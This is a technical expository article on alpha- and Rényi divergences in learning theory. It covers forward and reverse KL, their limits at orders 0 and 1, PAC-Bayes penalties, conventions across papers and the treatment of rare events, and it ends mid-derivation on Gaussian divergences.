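# Alpha-divergences and Rényi divergences as losses in learning theory: from KL to reverse KL

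## Why measure what a model has learned by a divergence?

A divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are the same. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published in 1951 and which underlies the standard training loss of language models and most classifiers. KL belongs to two larger, closely related families, the alpha-divergences and the Rényi divergences, each of which depends on one adjustable number called the order. One order gives KL, and among the alpha-divergences another gives KL with its two arguments swapped.

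### Log loss, entropy and the two KL divergences

A distribution over separate outcomes, such as the faces of a coin or the words of a vocabulary, is a list of probabilities that sum to one. A distribution over a continuous quantity, such as height, usually has a density, a function whose integral over a range of values gives the probability of that range. A model is a set of candidate distributions, usually one for each setting of some parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. P is the distribution that generates the data and Q is the one that a learner fits, with densities p and q. In every divergence below, P is the target and comes first in the forward direction. The learner does not know P and has only a finite sample from it, the training data, and perhaps a second sample, the test data, not used for fitting.

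The usual score for a fitted distribution Q is the log loss. For an outcome x, this is −ln q(x), measured in nats, which is small when Q gave x a high probability. Suppose a fair coin, P = (0.5, 0.5), lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the distribution that makes those tosses most probable, is Q = (0.9, 0.1). Its log loss is 0.105 nats on each head and 2.303 on each tail, which averages 0.325 over the training tosses. Over new tosses, half of them tails, the average is 1.204.

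The risk is the expected loss on new data. (Statisticians who estimate whole distributions also use "risk" for the expected divergence of the estimate from the true distribution.) The generalisation gap, here 0.879 nats, is the risk minus the average loss on the training data. The training loss underestimates the risk because the learner chose Q to fit those same ten tosses.

Part of the risk has nothing to do with the learner. Even someone who knew that the coin was fair would incur a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693 on every toss. The expected log loss of P on its own outcomes is the entropy H(P). It grows as the probabilities become more even, and for k equally likely outcomes it equals ln k. Writing E_P for the average over outcomes from P, and adding and subtracting ln p:

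E_P[−ln q] = E_P[−ln p] + E_P[ln(p/q)]

E_P[−ln q] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The last term is forward KL, the average of ln(p/q) over the target. For the coin it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats, which equals the expected log loss of 1.204 minus the entropy of 0.693. Since H(P) does not depend on Q, minimising expected log loss also minimises forward KL, as Jeon and Van Roy (2024) prove in a short lemma in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*. They then measure error by KL because its minimum is zero. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, calls the expected log loss the generalisation loss and the forward KL the generalisation error.

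The same algebra applies to language models, whose training loss is the log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) gives the proof for whole token sequences. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), the entropy term is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can get below.

Training compares the model with the sample instead of the true distribution. On a finite sample, the average log loss equals the entropy of the empirical distribution (the observed frequencies) plus the forward KL from that distribution to the model. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises this KL, and *Stability as a Liability* (2026) concludes that it places no direct constraint on the model outside the sample. In the coin example, the observed frequencies and Q are both (0.9, 0.1), so the KL from the sample to Q is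 zero, while the KL from the truth to Q is 0.511.

Reverse KL swaps the arguments, so KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q/p) over the fitted distribution. For the coin it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. This is smaller than forward KL because reverse KL gives less weight to Q's worst error, which is assigning tails a fifth of their true probability. Forward KL weights that error by the true probability of tails, 0.5, and reverse KL weights it by their probability under Q, 0.1. Reverse KL is also harder to measure on data because it contains ln p(x), which the learner does not know.

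### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

No learner can close the generalisation gap without assuming something beforehand. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that send each of the numbers 0 to 18 to one of those numbers. Suppose a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that agree with these observations, including the obvious-looking rule that every number goes to itself. Among them, every value for the input 0 is equally common, so a learner who began by treating all functions as equally likely has learned nothing about the value at 0.

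Bayesian statistics expresses the assumption as a prior, a distribution over the model's parameters that the learner fixes before seeing data. The posterior is the distribution over parameters obtained by multiplying the prior by the probability that each parameter setting gives to the data, then rescaling so that the total is one. Averaging the model's forecasts over the posterior gives the predictive distribution. If the prior treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, nine heads in ten tosses give a predictive probability of heads of 10/12, or 0.833. The forward KL from the fair coin to this predictive distribution is 0.294 nats, compared with 0.511 for maximum likelihood.

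Jeon and Van Roy show that, beyond this example, no forecast has a lower expected forward KL, averaged over the posterior, than the predictive distribution. This result is for forward KL. For other divergences, Zhu and Rohwer (1995) proposed other averages over the posterior in *Bayesian Invariant Measurements of Generalisation*.

### Reasons to look beyond forward KL

KL is not a distance in the geometric sense, because it violates the triangle inequality and, as the coin example showed, depends on the order of its arguments. A user therefore has to decide which direction matters. Forward KL is the relevant one for someone who insures against tail events, while reverse KL better suits someone who will generate samples from Q and wants each of them to be plausible under P.

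KL can also be infinite. Suppose P = (1/2, 1/2) is a fair coin. Three tosses all land heads with probability 1/8, and maximum likelihood then gives Q = (1, 0). The forward KL is infinite because Q gives tails zero probability, while the reverse KL is only ln 2. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) uses this same pair of distributions to show that a divergence can be infinite. Since a sample of any size has some chance of being all heads, the expected forward KL of the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite at every sample size, even though the estimate is nearly always close to P when the sample is large. Expected forward KL is therefore a poor summary of how well maximum likelihood performs here, because one very unlikely sample is enough to make it infinite.

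In practice, a divergence also cannot rank models for which it is infinite. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compares three policies (language models viewed as distributions over answers) whose reverse KL to the target is infinite. Alpha-divergences close to reverse KL are large but finite for all three and rank them clearly. The paper puts the exponent on the policy, so its values near 1 correspond to orders near 0 when the exponent is on the target.

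KL is preferable to raw log loss because it does not depend on how the outcomes are coded. Suppose heights are uniform between 1.5 and 2 metres. The density is 2 per metre, and the log loss of the true distribution is −0.693. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) points out that expected log loss can be negative for densities. In centimetres the density is 0.02 and the log loss is 3.912, although the distribution of heights is the same. The units cancel in the ratio p/q, so KL is the same in metres and centimetres.

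This is a good requirement, but many divergences besides KL meet it. Many obey the data-processing inequality, which says that applying the same operation to the outcomes of both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. A one-to-one recoding has an inverse, and neither can increase the divergence, so both leave it unchanged. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, note that the inequality holds for every f-divergence, which is an average under Q of a convex function of p/q that is zero where the ratio is one. KL, the chi-squared divergence, the total variation distance and the squared Hellinger distance are all f-divergences. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and it never exceeds 2. For the fair coin and Q = (1, 0) it is 0.586.

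Jeon and Van Roy observe that, apart from degenerate cases, KL is the only f-divergence that comes with a proper loss, meaning a score on single outcomes whose expected value is lowest for the true distribution. A learner can therefore minimise forward KL using only samples from the target. This is a strong argument for forward KL when only samples are available, but a weak one when the target has a known formula. Forward KL may still not weigh mistakes the way a given user needs.

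### Three places where a divergence enters

Learning theory uses divergences for three different jobs, and papers that speak of "replacing KL" may mean any of them.

| Use | P | Q | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | True distribution of the data | Learned distribution of the data | Forward KL |
| Complexity penalty | Prior over predictors | Posterior over predictors | Reverse KL |
| Objective | Target to approximate | Approximation from a simple family | Reverse KL in variational inference, either direction in language-model training |

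As a loss, the divergence compares the true distribution with the estimated one. Zhu and Rohwer describe it as what remains when one tests a fitted distribution on ever more data. Kim (2026), in *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning*, averages the forward KL over possible training sets. For exponential-family models, a class that includes the Gaussian distributions, Kim splits this average into three non-negative parts. Model error is the KL from the truth to the nearest distribution in the model, which more data cannot reduce. Data bias is the KL from that nearest distribution to a central average of the trained models. Variance is the average KL from the central average to the individual trained models.

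The penalty arises in bounds on the risk. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a finite set of M predictors and a loss between 0 and 1. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the risk of one predictor fixed in advance exceeds its training loss by at most 0.012. If the learner picks the best of 1,000 after seeing the data, the allowance rises to 0.022, because ln M enters the formula as the price of choosing. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to infinite sets. The learner draws a predictor at random from a posterior Q, which in this setting may be any distribution chosen after seeing the data, and KL(Q‖P) from the prior P takes the place of ln M. In the form that *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses, for a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

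average risk ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

With a uniform prior over 1,000 predictors, a posterior concentrated on one of them has a KL of ln 1,000 = 6.91, which is ln M again. A posterior spread evenly over 100 of them has a KL of only ln 10 = 2.30, so spreading the posterior lowers the penalty. The bound is useful only when the posterior stays within the prior's support, because otherwise the KL is infinite. For example, a prior with a density over network weights gives probability zero to any single setting of them, so a posterior concentrated on one trained network has an infinite penalty. This restriction motivates *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022).

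As an objective, the divergence measures how well a convenient distribution approximates one that is hard to work with. The exact posterior is often hard to work with because normalizing it requires an integral Z over all parameter settings. Variational inference instead picks the member of a simple family, such as Gaussians, with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. In language-model training, the target is a distribution over responses. *APO* (2025) uses the common labels "mode-covering" for forward KL, where Q spreads over everything the target covers, and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where Q concentrates on some of the target's peaks.

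The penalty and the objective are easy to confuse because for KL they are tied together. If the training loss is the total log loss on the data, then for every Q

average training loss under Q + KL(Q‖prior) = KL(Q‖posterior) − ln Z

Z does not depend on Q, so minimising the left side, where KL is a penalty, selects the same Q as minimising the right side, where KL is the objective. Other divergences generally break this equality, and Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019) build their argument in *Generalized Variational Inference* on the difference. Replacing the KL on the left changes how strongly the prior affects the answer, and *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists robustness to a wrong prior as the benefit. Replacing the KL on the right leaves the posterior unchanged and alters only its approximation. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that replacements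 on the right are suboptimal when judged by the left side, but grant that they often work better in practice when the prior or the model is wrong or the simple family is too small.

The order can therefore have a different effect in each role. Except at a few extreme orders, a divergence in these families is zero only when its arguments coincide. When the divergence is the objective, the order matters only if the simple family leaves out the target, because otherwise every order selects the target. When the divergence is the loss, the order would not matter to a learner who knew P and could choose any Q. It matters in practice because finite data leave several candidates for P, and the learner has to hedge among them. When the divergence is a penalty, the order affects the trade-off between fitting the data and staying near the prior, however rich the family, because the posterior is not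 meant to equal the prior. The order does not change the actual risk of any given posterior.

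## What are alpha-divergences, and do they run from KL to reverse KL?

Two families of divergences connect forward and reverse KL, and both start from a single number, the affinity of P and Q:

affinity = ∫ p^α q^(1−α)

For discrete outcomes, a sum replaces the integral. The order α is the exponent on the target P. At orders between 0 and 1, p^α q^(1−α) is a weighted geometric mean of the two densities, so the affinity is 1 when P and Q coincide and 0 when they have no outcomes in common. At orders above 1, the affinity is 1 when they coincide and larger otherwise. For the fair coin P = (0.5, 0.5) and the fit Q = (0.9, 0.1), the affinity at order 1/2 is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894.

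The Rényi divergence and the power divergence turn this number into a measure of difference:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(affinity) / (α − 1)

A_α(P‖Q) = (1 − affinity) / (α(1 − α))

At order 1/2, the coin has a Rényi divergence of 0.223 and a power divergence of 0.422. The power divergence is Shun-ichi Amari's alpha-divergence with the parameter relabelled.

### Where the formulas come from

Herman Chernoff's work on hypothesis testing brought the affinity into statistics in the early 1950s. Suppose someone must decide from n independent tosses whether a coin is P or Q, and picks whichever makes the tosses more probable. The probability of a mistake when the coin is P plus the probability of a mistake when it is Q equals the sum, over all sequences of tosses, of the smaller of the sequence's probabilities under P and Q. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their weighted geometric mean, so this total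 is at most the affinity raised to the power n. At order 1/2, the bound for twenty tosses is 0.894^20 = 0.107.

Chernoff's method then uses the order that minimizes the affinity. For this coin, that order is about 0.54, which is only a tiny improvement over 1/2. The Chernoff information is the negative logarithm of the minimum affinity, here 0.112 per toss. Van Erven and Harremoës describe it as an asymptotically tight bound on both kinds of error.

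The Rényi divergence uses a logarithm for a different reason, which is to make it additive over independent experiments. For such experiments the affinities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Alfréd Rényi studied additivity in a 1961 paper on measures of entropy, where he showed that Shannon's entropy shares this property with a whole family of entropies with a parameter α. The Rényi entropy of a distribution over k outcomes is ln k minus its Rényi divergence from the uniform distribution.

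Amari's version came out of information geometry, which treats a set of distributions as a curved surface. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-box α-divergence Minimization*, write it in a form that they credit to Amari's work of 1985:

A_α(P‖Q) = ∫ [αp + (1 − α)q − p^α q^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

When both densities integrate to one, this reduces to the shorter formula above. The longer formula shows why the divergence is never negative. At orders between 0 and 1, the bracket is a weighted arithmetic mean minus the matching geometric mean, which is nonnegative at every point. At orders outside that range, the bracket and the denominator both change sign, so their ratio stays nonnegative.

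Because both divergences depend on P and Q only through the affinity, either one determines the other at any order except 0 and 1:

D_α = ln(1 − α(1 − α)A_α) / (α − 1)

A_α = (1 − e^((α−1)D_α)) / (α(1 − α))

At a fixed positive order, the Rényi divergence D_α increases with the power divergence A_α, so fitting one Q to one target gives the same answer with either loss. This equivalence fails when the loss is an average over many targets, such as one for each position in a text. A small change in A_α changes D_α by α/affinity times as much. At order 1/2, that factor is 0.56 when the affinity is 0.894 and 5 when it is 0.1, so averaging Rényi divergences gives badly fitted positions more weight than averaging power divergences does.

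### The limits at orders 1 and 0

Suppose that P and Q give positive probability to the same outcomes. The affinity is then ∫p = 1 at order 1 and ∫q = 1 at order 0, and the power divergence becomes 0/0 at both. The slope of the affinity settles what happens nearby. Its derivative with respect to α is

∫ p^α q^(1−α) ln(p/q)

At α = 1, the derivative of the affinity with respect to α is the average of ln(p/q) over P, which is KL(P‖Q). So when α is just below 1, 1 − affinity is about (1 − α)KL(P‖Q). Dividing by α(1 − α) gives about KL(P‖Q)/α, which tends to forward KL as α approaches 1.

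At order 0, the derivative of the affinity is the average of ln(p/q) over Q, which is −KL(Q‖P). So for small positive α, 1 − affinity is about α KL(Q‖P). Dividing by α(1 − α) gives about KL(Q‖P)/(1 − α), which tends to reverse KL as α falls to 0. The power divergence therefore runs from one KL to the other.

These steps swap a limit with an integral. Van Erven and Harremoës justify the swap as the order rises to 1 by showing that the integrand (p − p^α q^(1−α))/(1 − α) increases with α. As the order falls to 1, the limit can fail because the divergence may be infinite at every order above 1.

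The Rényi divergence shares the limit at order 1, since ln(affinity) and affinity − 1 are nearly equal when the affinity is close to 1. At order 0 it behaves differently. Its denominator, α − 1, tends to −1 and does not vanish, so nothing offsets the vanishing numerator. The limit is

D_0(P‖Q) = −ln Q(p > 0)

where Q(p > 0) is the probability under Q of the outcomes that P can produce. When the supports agree, that probability is 1 and the divergence is zero, however different P and Q are. It is zero for any two coins that can each land both ways. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence*, leave order 0 out of their table of special cases "because the limit is not a divergence". Rényi's original paper put α = 0 straight into the formula, which gives zero for every pair. Van Erven and Harremoës prefer the limit because it at least detects when Q produces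 outcomes that P cannot.

Dividing by the order repairs the limit. Near order 0, D_α is about α KL(Q‖P), so D_α/α tends to reverse KL. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, build this factor into their definition. The coin shows the difference:

| Order | Affinity | Rényi | Rényi ÷ order | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
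| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.038 | 0.383 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.223 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| 0.9 | 0.956 | 0.451 | 0.501 | 0.490 |
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 2.778 | 1.022 | 0.511 | 0.889 |

At any fixed order α, dividing the objective by α doesn't change which Q minimises it. As α falls towards 0, the best Q therefore approaches a minimiser of reverse KL with or without the factor 1/α, provided the minimisers behave regularly. Without the factor, the objective flattens towards zero for every Q with the right support, and at order 0 it no longer distinguishes between them. The factor does matter when the divergence is a penalty added to a training loss, because rescaling the penalty changes the balance between the two.

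Some papers state the order-0 limit wrongly. *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (Bsila, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the Rényi divergence's exponent on the fitted distribution Q, so its order 0 is order 1 in the convention used here. Its table of special cases gives the limit at its order 0 as KL(P‖Q), but by the argument above the limit is −ln P(q > 0), which is zero when the supports agree. For the coin, its formula gives about 0.005 at its order 0.01, while KL(P‖Q) is 0.511. The error does not affect the paper's algorithms, which use fixed orders. Its description of the limit as "fully mass-covering" is still reasonable for the best Q, which approaches a minimiser of KL(P‖Q).

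### Other routes between the two KLs

The power divergence moves continuously from reverse to forward KL, but it is not a weighted average of them. For the coin, the equal-weight average of the two KLs is 0.439, while the power divergence at order 1/2 is 0.422. The gap can be much larger. If Q is (1, 0) instead, forward KL is infinite, so any weighted average that includes it is also infinite, but the power divergence at order 1/2 is 1.17.

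There is an exact relation between the Rényi divergence and two KLs, but it brings in a third distribution R. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that at every positive order other than 1

(1 − α)D_α(P‖Q) = the lowest value over R of α KL(R‖P) + (1 − α)KL(R‖Q)

At orders between 0 and 1, the best R has a density proportional to p^α q^(1−α). For the coin at order 1/2, R is (0.75, 0.25). Its KL divergence is 0.131 to P and 0.092 to Q, and their average, 0.112, is half the Rényi divergence of 0.223. R is a compromise between P and Q, and the Rényi divergence measures how far R is from both.

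The Jensen–Shannon family, which returns in the experiments on language models, puts an ordinary mixture in the middle instead. Let M = βP + (1 − β)Q for a weight β between 0 and 1. The divergence is

β KL(P‖M) + (1 − β)KL(Q‖M)

and dividing it by β(1 − β) gives a quantity that tends to forward KL as β goes to 0 and to reverse KL as β goes to 1. At β = 1/2 the coin has M = (0.7, 0.3) and a rescaled value of 0.407. This family therefore has the same endpoints as the power divergence and a different path between them, so "interpolating between the KLs" does not identify a loss by itself.

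### Properties that later arguments use

**Skew symmetry.** Swapping P and Q while replacing α by 1 − α leaves the affinity unchanged. The factor α(1 − α) is also unchanged, so A_α(P‖Q) = A_{1−α}(Q‖P). For the Rényi divergence the denominators differ, which leaves a factor:

D_α(P‖Q) = (α/(1 − α)) D_{1−α}(Q‖P)

Only at order 1/2 are the two arguments interchangeable.

**Growth with the order.** The Rényi divergence is the logarithm of a power mean, the average over P of (p/q)^(α−1), raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Power means never fall as their exponent grows, so D_α never falls as the order grows. At orders up to 1, it stays constant only when p/q is constant wherever P has mass, meaning P is Q restricted to some event. The rescaled version can fall. In the coin example it equals 0.511 at order 1, rises to 0.532 at order 1.5, returns to 0.511 at order 2 and then declines towards zero, because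 D_α never exceeds ln 5. The power divergence can also fall. Between orders 0 and 1 it rises for this coin and, by skew symmetry, would fall if P and Q were swapped.

Skew symmetry and growth together tie the orders between 0 and 1 to one another. For 0 < α ≤ β < 1, van Erven and Harremoës show that

(α/β) × ((1 − β)/(1 − α)) × D_β ≤ D_α ≤ D_β

A sequence of estimates that converges at one such order therefore converges at all of them. But the factor on the left shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so a small divergence at order 1/2 puts no upper bound on forward KL.

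**Data processing.** Both divergences obey the data-processing inequality at every positive order. At orders between 0 and 1, the function p^α q^(1−α) is concave, so merging outcomes can only raise the affinity. Above order 1, the function is convex, so merging can only lower it. In both cases, the signs of the denominators ensure that the divergence cannot increase. For example, two tosses of the coin have a Rényi divergence of 0.446 at order 1/2. Recording only whether the tosses match, which has probability 0.5 under P and 0.82 under Q, reduces the divergence to 0.123. For continuous data, the Rényi divergence is the supremum of the values obtained by dividing the data into finitely many bins.

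**Additivity.** The Rényi divergence between n independent samples from P and n from Q is n times the divergence for one sample, because the affinities multiply. The power divergence does not add this way because it has no logarithm. For twenty tosses at order 1/2, the Rényi divergence is 4.46, while the power divergence is 3.57 and cannot exceed 4 for any number of tosses. When outcomes are dependent, such as successive words in a text, forward KL still splits into a sum of average conditional terms. At other orders, the affinity is the average of a product of dependent factors, so the Rényi divergence no longer splits into such a sum.

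**Convexity.** Every local minimum of a convex objective is global, and an equal mixture of two candidates never has a value above the average of theirs. The power divergence is jointly convex in P and Q at every order. The Rényi divergence is jointly convex only at orders from 0 to 1, where the affinity is concave and minus its logarithm is therefore convex. Above order 1 it remains convex in Q but can lose convexity in P. For example, at order 2 with Q = (0.01, 0.99), the divergence is 3.23 for P = (0.5, 0.5) and 4.61 for P = (1, 0), which average 3.92, but the halfway point P = (0.75, 0.25) gives 4.03. At every order, the Rényi divergence still satisfies the weaker rule that the divergence between two mixtures made with the same weights is at most the larger of the divergences between their corresponding parts.

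**Special orders.** Several familiar quantities appear at particular orders. At order 1/2 the affinity equals 1 − H/2, where H is the squared Hellinger distance, so D_{1/2} = −2 ln(1 − H/2) and A_{1/2} = 2H. At order 2, D_2 = ln(1 + χ²) and A_2 = χ²/2, where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the sum of (p − q)²/q. As the order goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q. Information theorists read that limit as the worst-case regret, the most extra code length that anyone can incur on a single outcome by using a code built for Q instead of P. For the coin the largest ratio is 0.5/0.1 on tails, and its logarithm is 1.609. The quantities come in a fixed sequence:

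H ≤ D_{1/2} ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ D_2 ≤ χ²

For the coin these are 0.211, 0.223, 0.511, 1.022 and 1.778. For orders α up to 1, a generalisation of Pinsker's inequality also shows that the Rényi divergence is at least (α/2)V², where V is the sum of the absolute differences |p − q|. The coin has V = 0.8, so the lower bound is 0.16 at order 1/2 and 0.32 at order 1.

The choice of order has little effect on a fit that is already close throughout. Let P and Q belong to the same smooth model, with parameters that differ by a small amount δ. Then D_α is approximately (α/2)Jδ², where J is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log density as the parameter changes. Dividing by α gives Jδ²/2, which also approximates the power divergence at every order. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.51, 0.49), forward KL, reverse KL and everything between them on the power path round to 0.00020. For two Gaussians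 with equal variances, the Rényi divergence divided by the order is exactly the same at every order.

Skew symmetry extends the Rényi divergence to negative orders, but the factor α/(1 − α) is then negative. The divergence becomes zero or negative, and data processing can raise it but never lower it. It still never falls as the order rises. Rényi held that only positive orders measure information. *On Sibson's α-Mutual Information* (Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar, 2022) puts a minus sign in front of a related quantity to restore the usual properties, and uses negative orders for lower bounds on the risk of Bayesian estimators. The power divergence keeps the usual properties without an added minus sign, because its denominator also changes sign at order 0. At order −1 the coin has a Rényi divergence of −0.247 and a power divergence of 0.320. The power divergence at this order is half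 the chi-squared divergence with P and Q exchanged.

### Conventions in use

The meaning of α varies across this literature. Esposito and colleagues use "α-divergence" for the Rényi divergence, while Hernández-Lobato and colleagues use it for the power divergence. Sajid and colleagues warn that the Rényi, Amari and Tsallis divergences all use the letter, although simple formulas convert one into another. In the table, a is the parameter as printed in each paper, and α is the order on the target.

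| Formula with parameter a | Order on target | Equals | KL limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, exponent on target: ln ∫ p^a q^(1−a) / (a − 1) | α = a | D_α | a → 1: forward |
| Rényi, exponent on fit: ln ∫ q^a p^(1−a) / (a − 1) | α = 1 − a | D_α(1 − α)/α | a → 1: reverse |
| Rescaled Rényi: ln ∫ p^a q^(1−a) / (a(a − 1)) | α = a | D_α/α | a → 1: forward; a → 0: reverse |
| Amari, on target: 4(1 − ∫ p^((1+a)/2) q^((1−a)/2)) / (1 − a²) | α = (1 + a)/2 | A_α | a → 1: forward; a → −1: reverse |
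| Amari, on fit: the same with p and q exchanged | α = (1 − a)/2 | A_α | a → 1: reverse; a → −1: forward |
| Tsallis: (∫ p^a q^(1−a) − 1) / (a − 1) | α = a | αA_α | a → 1: forward |

Even two papers that both use Amari's range from −1 to 1 can disagree about which end is forward KL. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, train a student language model to match a teacher and put the exponent (1 + a)/2 on the teacher, which is the target, so a = 1 gives forward KL. Bsila and colleagues write Amari's formula with (1 + a)/2 on the fitted distribution, so a = 1 gives reverse KL. Sajid and colleagues switch conventions within one paper. Their definition puts the exponent on the true posterior, but the bound they then derive puts it on the approximation.

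The verbal labels are also inconsistent across papers. Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005) calls reverse KL "exclusive" and forward KL "inclusive". Mean-field variational inference minimises reverse KL. Sajid and colleagues use "exclusivity" for fits that cover the whole posterior and "inclusivity" for fits that settle on its peak, the opposite of the usual sense.

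## How does the order change the treatment of tails and rare events?

A fitted model can give too little probability to outcomes that the target produces, or too much to outcomes that the target seldom produces. The order determines how heavily the loss penalizes each error, and therefore which error the best fit makes when the model family is too simple to avoid both.

### What each error costs

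Amari's form of the power divergence adds up one term for each outcome:

[αp + (1 − α)q − p^α q^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

Suppose Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has probability p under P. That outcome adds p/(1 − α) to the alpha-divergence at orders below 1, as Minka points out, and makes it infinite from order 1 upwards. An outcome with probability q under Q and zero under P adds q/α at positive orders and makes the divergence infinite at order 0 and below. At order 1/2, both errors add twice the misplaced probability. At order 0.9, the first error adds ten times the misplaced probability and the second only 1.11 times.

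The table gives the terms for one event whose two probabilities differ by a factor of 100, and for the limiting case where the smaller probability is zero.

| Order | P = 0.01, Q = 0.0001 | P = 0.01, Q = 0 | P = 0.0001, Q = 0.01 | P = 0, Q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0049 | 0.005 | 0.490 | ∞ |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.0094 | 0.010 | 0.0362 | ∞ |
| 1/2 | 0.0162 | 0.020 | 0.0162 | 0.020 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.0362 | ∞ | 0.0094 | 0.010 |
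| 2 | 0.490 | ∞ | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 16.7 | ∞ | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

Above order 1, an underestimated event's contribution to the divergence grows roughly as q(p/q)^α, so events with a large ratio p/q soon dominate the total. Below order 1, the contribution never exceeds p/(1 − α), however small q becomes.

Orders of 0 and below are zero-forcing, meaning the divergence is infinite unless q is zero wherever p is zero. Orders of 1 and above are zero-avoiding, meaning the divergence is infinite unless q is positive wherever p is positive. Orders between 0 and 1 have neither property. When the family cannot match the target, a mode-seeking divergence favours a Q that concentrates on part of the target, while a mass-covering one favours a Q that spreads over all of it, including the gaps.

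Papers do not always follow these definitions. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, treat mass-covering and zero-avoiding as the same property and attribute it to all positive orders. The strict property holds only for orders of at least 1. For example, at order 1/2, the power divergence between the fair coin and Q = (1, 0) is finite, although Q gives tails zero probability. Larger orders do have a stronger tendency to cover.

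The same ratio also affects training. Wang and colleagues show that when an algorithm draws samples from Q and moves them towards regions where p/q is higher, the gradient of the power divergence weights each sample by (p/q)^α. A sample that is 100 times as probable under P as under Q gets a weight of 1 at order 0, 10 at order 1/2, 100 at order 1 and 10,000 at order 2. *APO* derives a gradient for language models that contains the same factor.

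### What a small divergence guarantees about a rare event

By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between P and Q is at least the divergence between the two probabilities that they give to any single event. This limits how badly Q can misjudge a rare event. Suppose the Rényi divergence is 0.1 nats and Q gives some event a probability of one in a million. The largest probability that the event can have under P is then:

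| Order of the divergence | Largest true probability |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.03% |
| ∞ | 1.1 in a million |

Pairs of two-outcome distributions attain these limits, so no argument can improve them. Even a forward KL of 0.1 allows an event to be 12,000 times as likely as it is under Q, and only a high order rules this out.

Raising the order above 1 does not stop Q from giving rare events too much probability. If an event has a true probability of one in a million, Q can give it 9.5% while the Rényi divergence D(P‖Q) stays below 0.1 nats at every order from 1 to infinity. A reverse KL of 0.1 nats limits Q's probability for the event to 1.2%.

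Xu, He and Moka (2026), in *Beyond Global Divergences*, study the same asymmetry in small neighbourhoods of a parameter value. They restrict the divergence to the neighbourhood and compare it with the mass there. If it stays bounded relative to that mass, Q cannot put far too much mass in the neighbourhood when the arguments are in one order, or far too little when they are swapped. A divergence over the whole space gives neither guarantee. They construct fits whose reverse KL tends to zero, although the probability of a shrinking ball around the parameter value falls at a different rate under each fit than under the target.

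### When the divergences are finite

At orders between 0 and 1, the affinity lies between 0 and 1, so the power divergence is at most 1/(α(1 − α)). This bound is 4 at order 1/2, 11.1 at order 0.9 and 101 at order 0.99. It is the sum of 1/(1 − α), the penalty for Q missing all of P's mass, and 1/α, the penalty for Q placing all its mass where P has none. The Rényi divergence is unbounded because the logarithm of the affinity goes to minus infinity as the affinity goes to zero. Van Erven and Harremoës show that at these orders it is infinite only when P and Q have no overlap.

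From order 1 upwards, Q must cover everything that P can produce. Above order 1, Q's tails must also be heavy enough for the integral of p^α / q^(α−1) to converge. For two normal distributions with means μ_P and μ_Q and variances σ_P² and σ_Q², van Erven and Harremoës give the closed form

D_α(P‖Q) = α(μ_P − μ_Q)² / (2σ_α²) + ln(σ_α / (σ_P^(1−α) σ_Q^α)) / (1 − α)

where σ_α² = (1 − α)σ_P² + ασ_Q². The formula holds when σ_α² is positive, and otherwise the divergence is infinite. Between orders 0 and 1, σ_α² is an average of two variances and is always positive. Above order 1, the condition amounts to σ_Q² > (1 − 1/α)σ_P². At order 2 the fit needs more than half the target's variance, and as the order goes to infinity it needs all of it.

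Take the target N(0, 4), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the fit N(0, 1). Then σ_α² = 4 − 3α, and the divergence is

D_α = ln(4 − 3α) / (2(1 − α)) − ln 2

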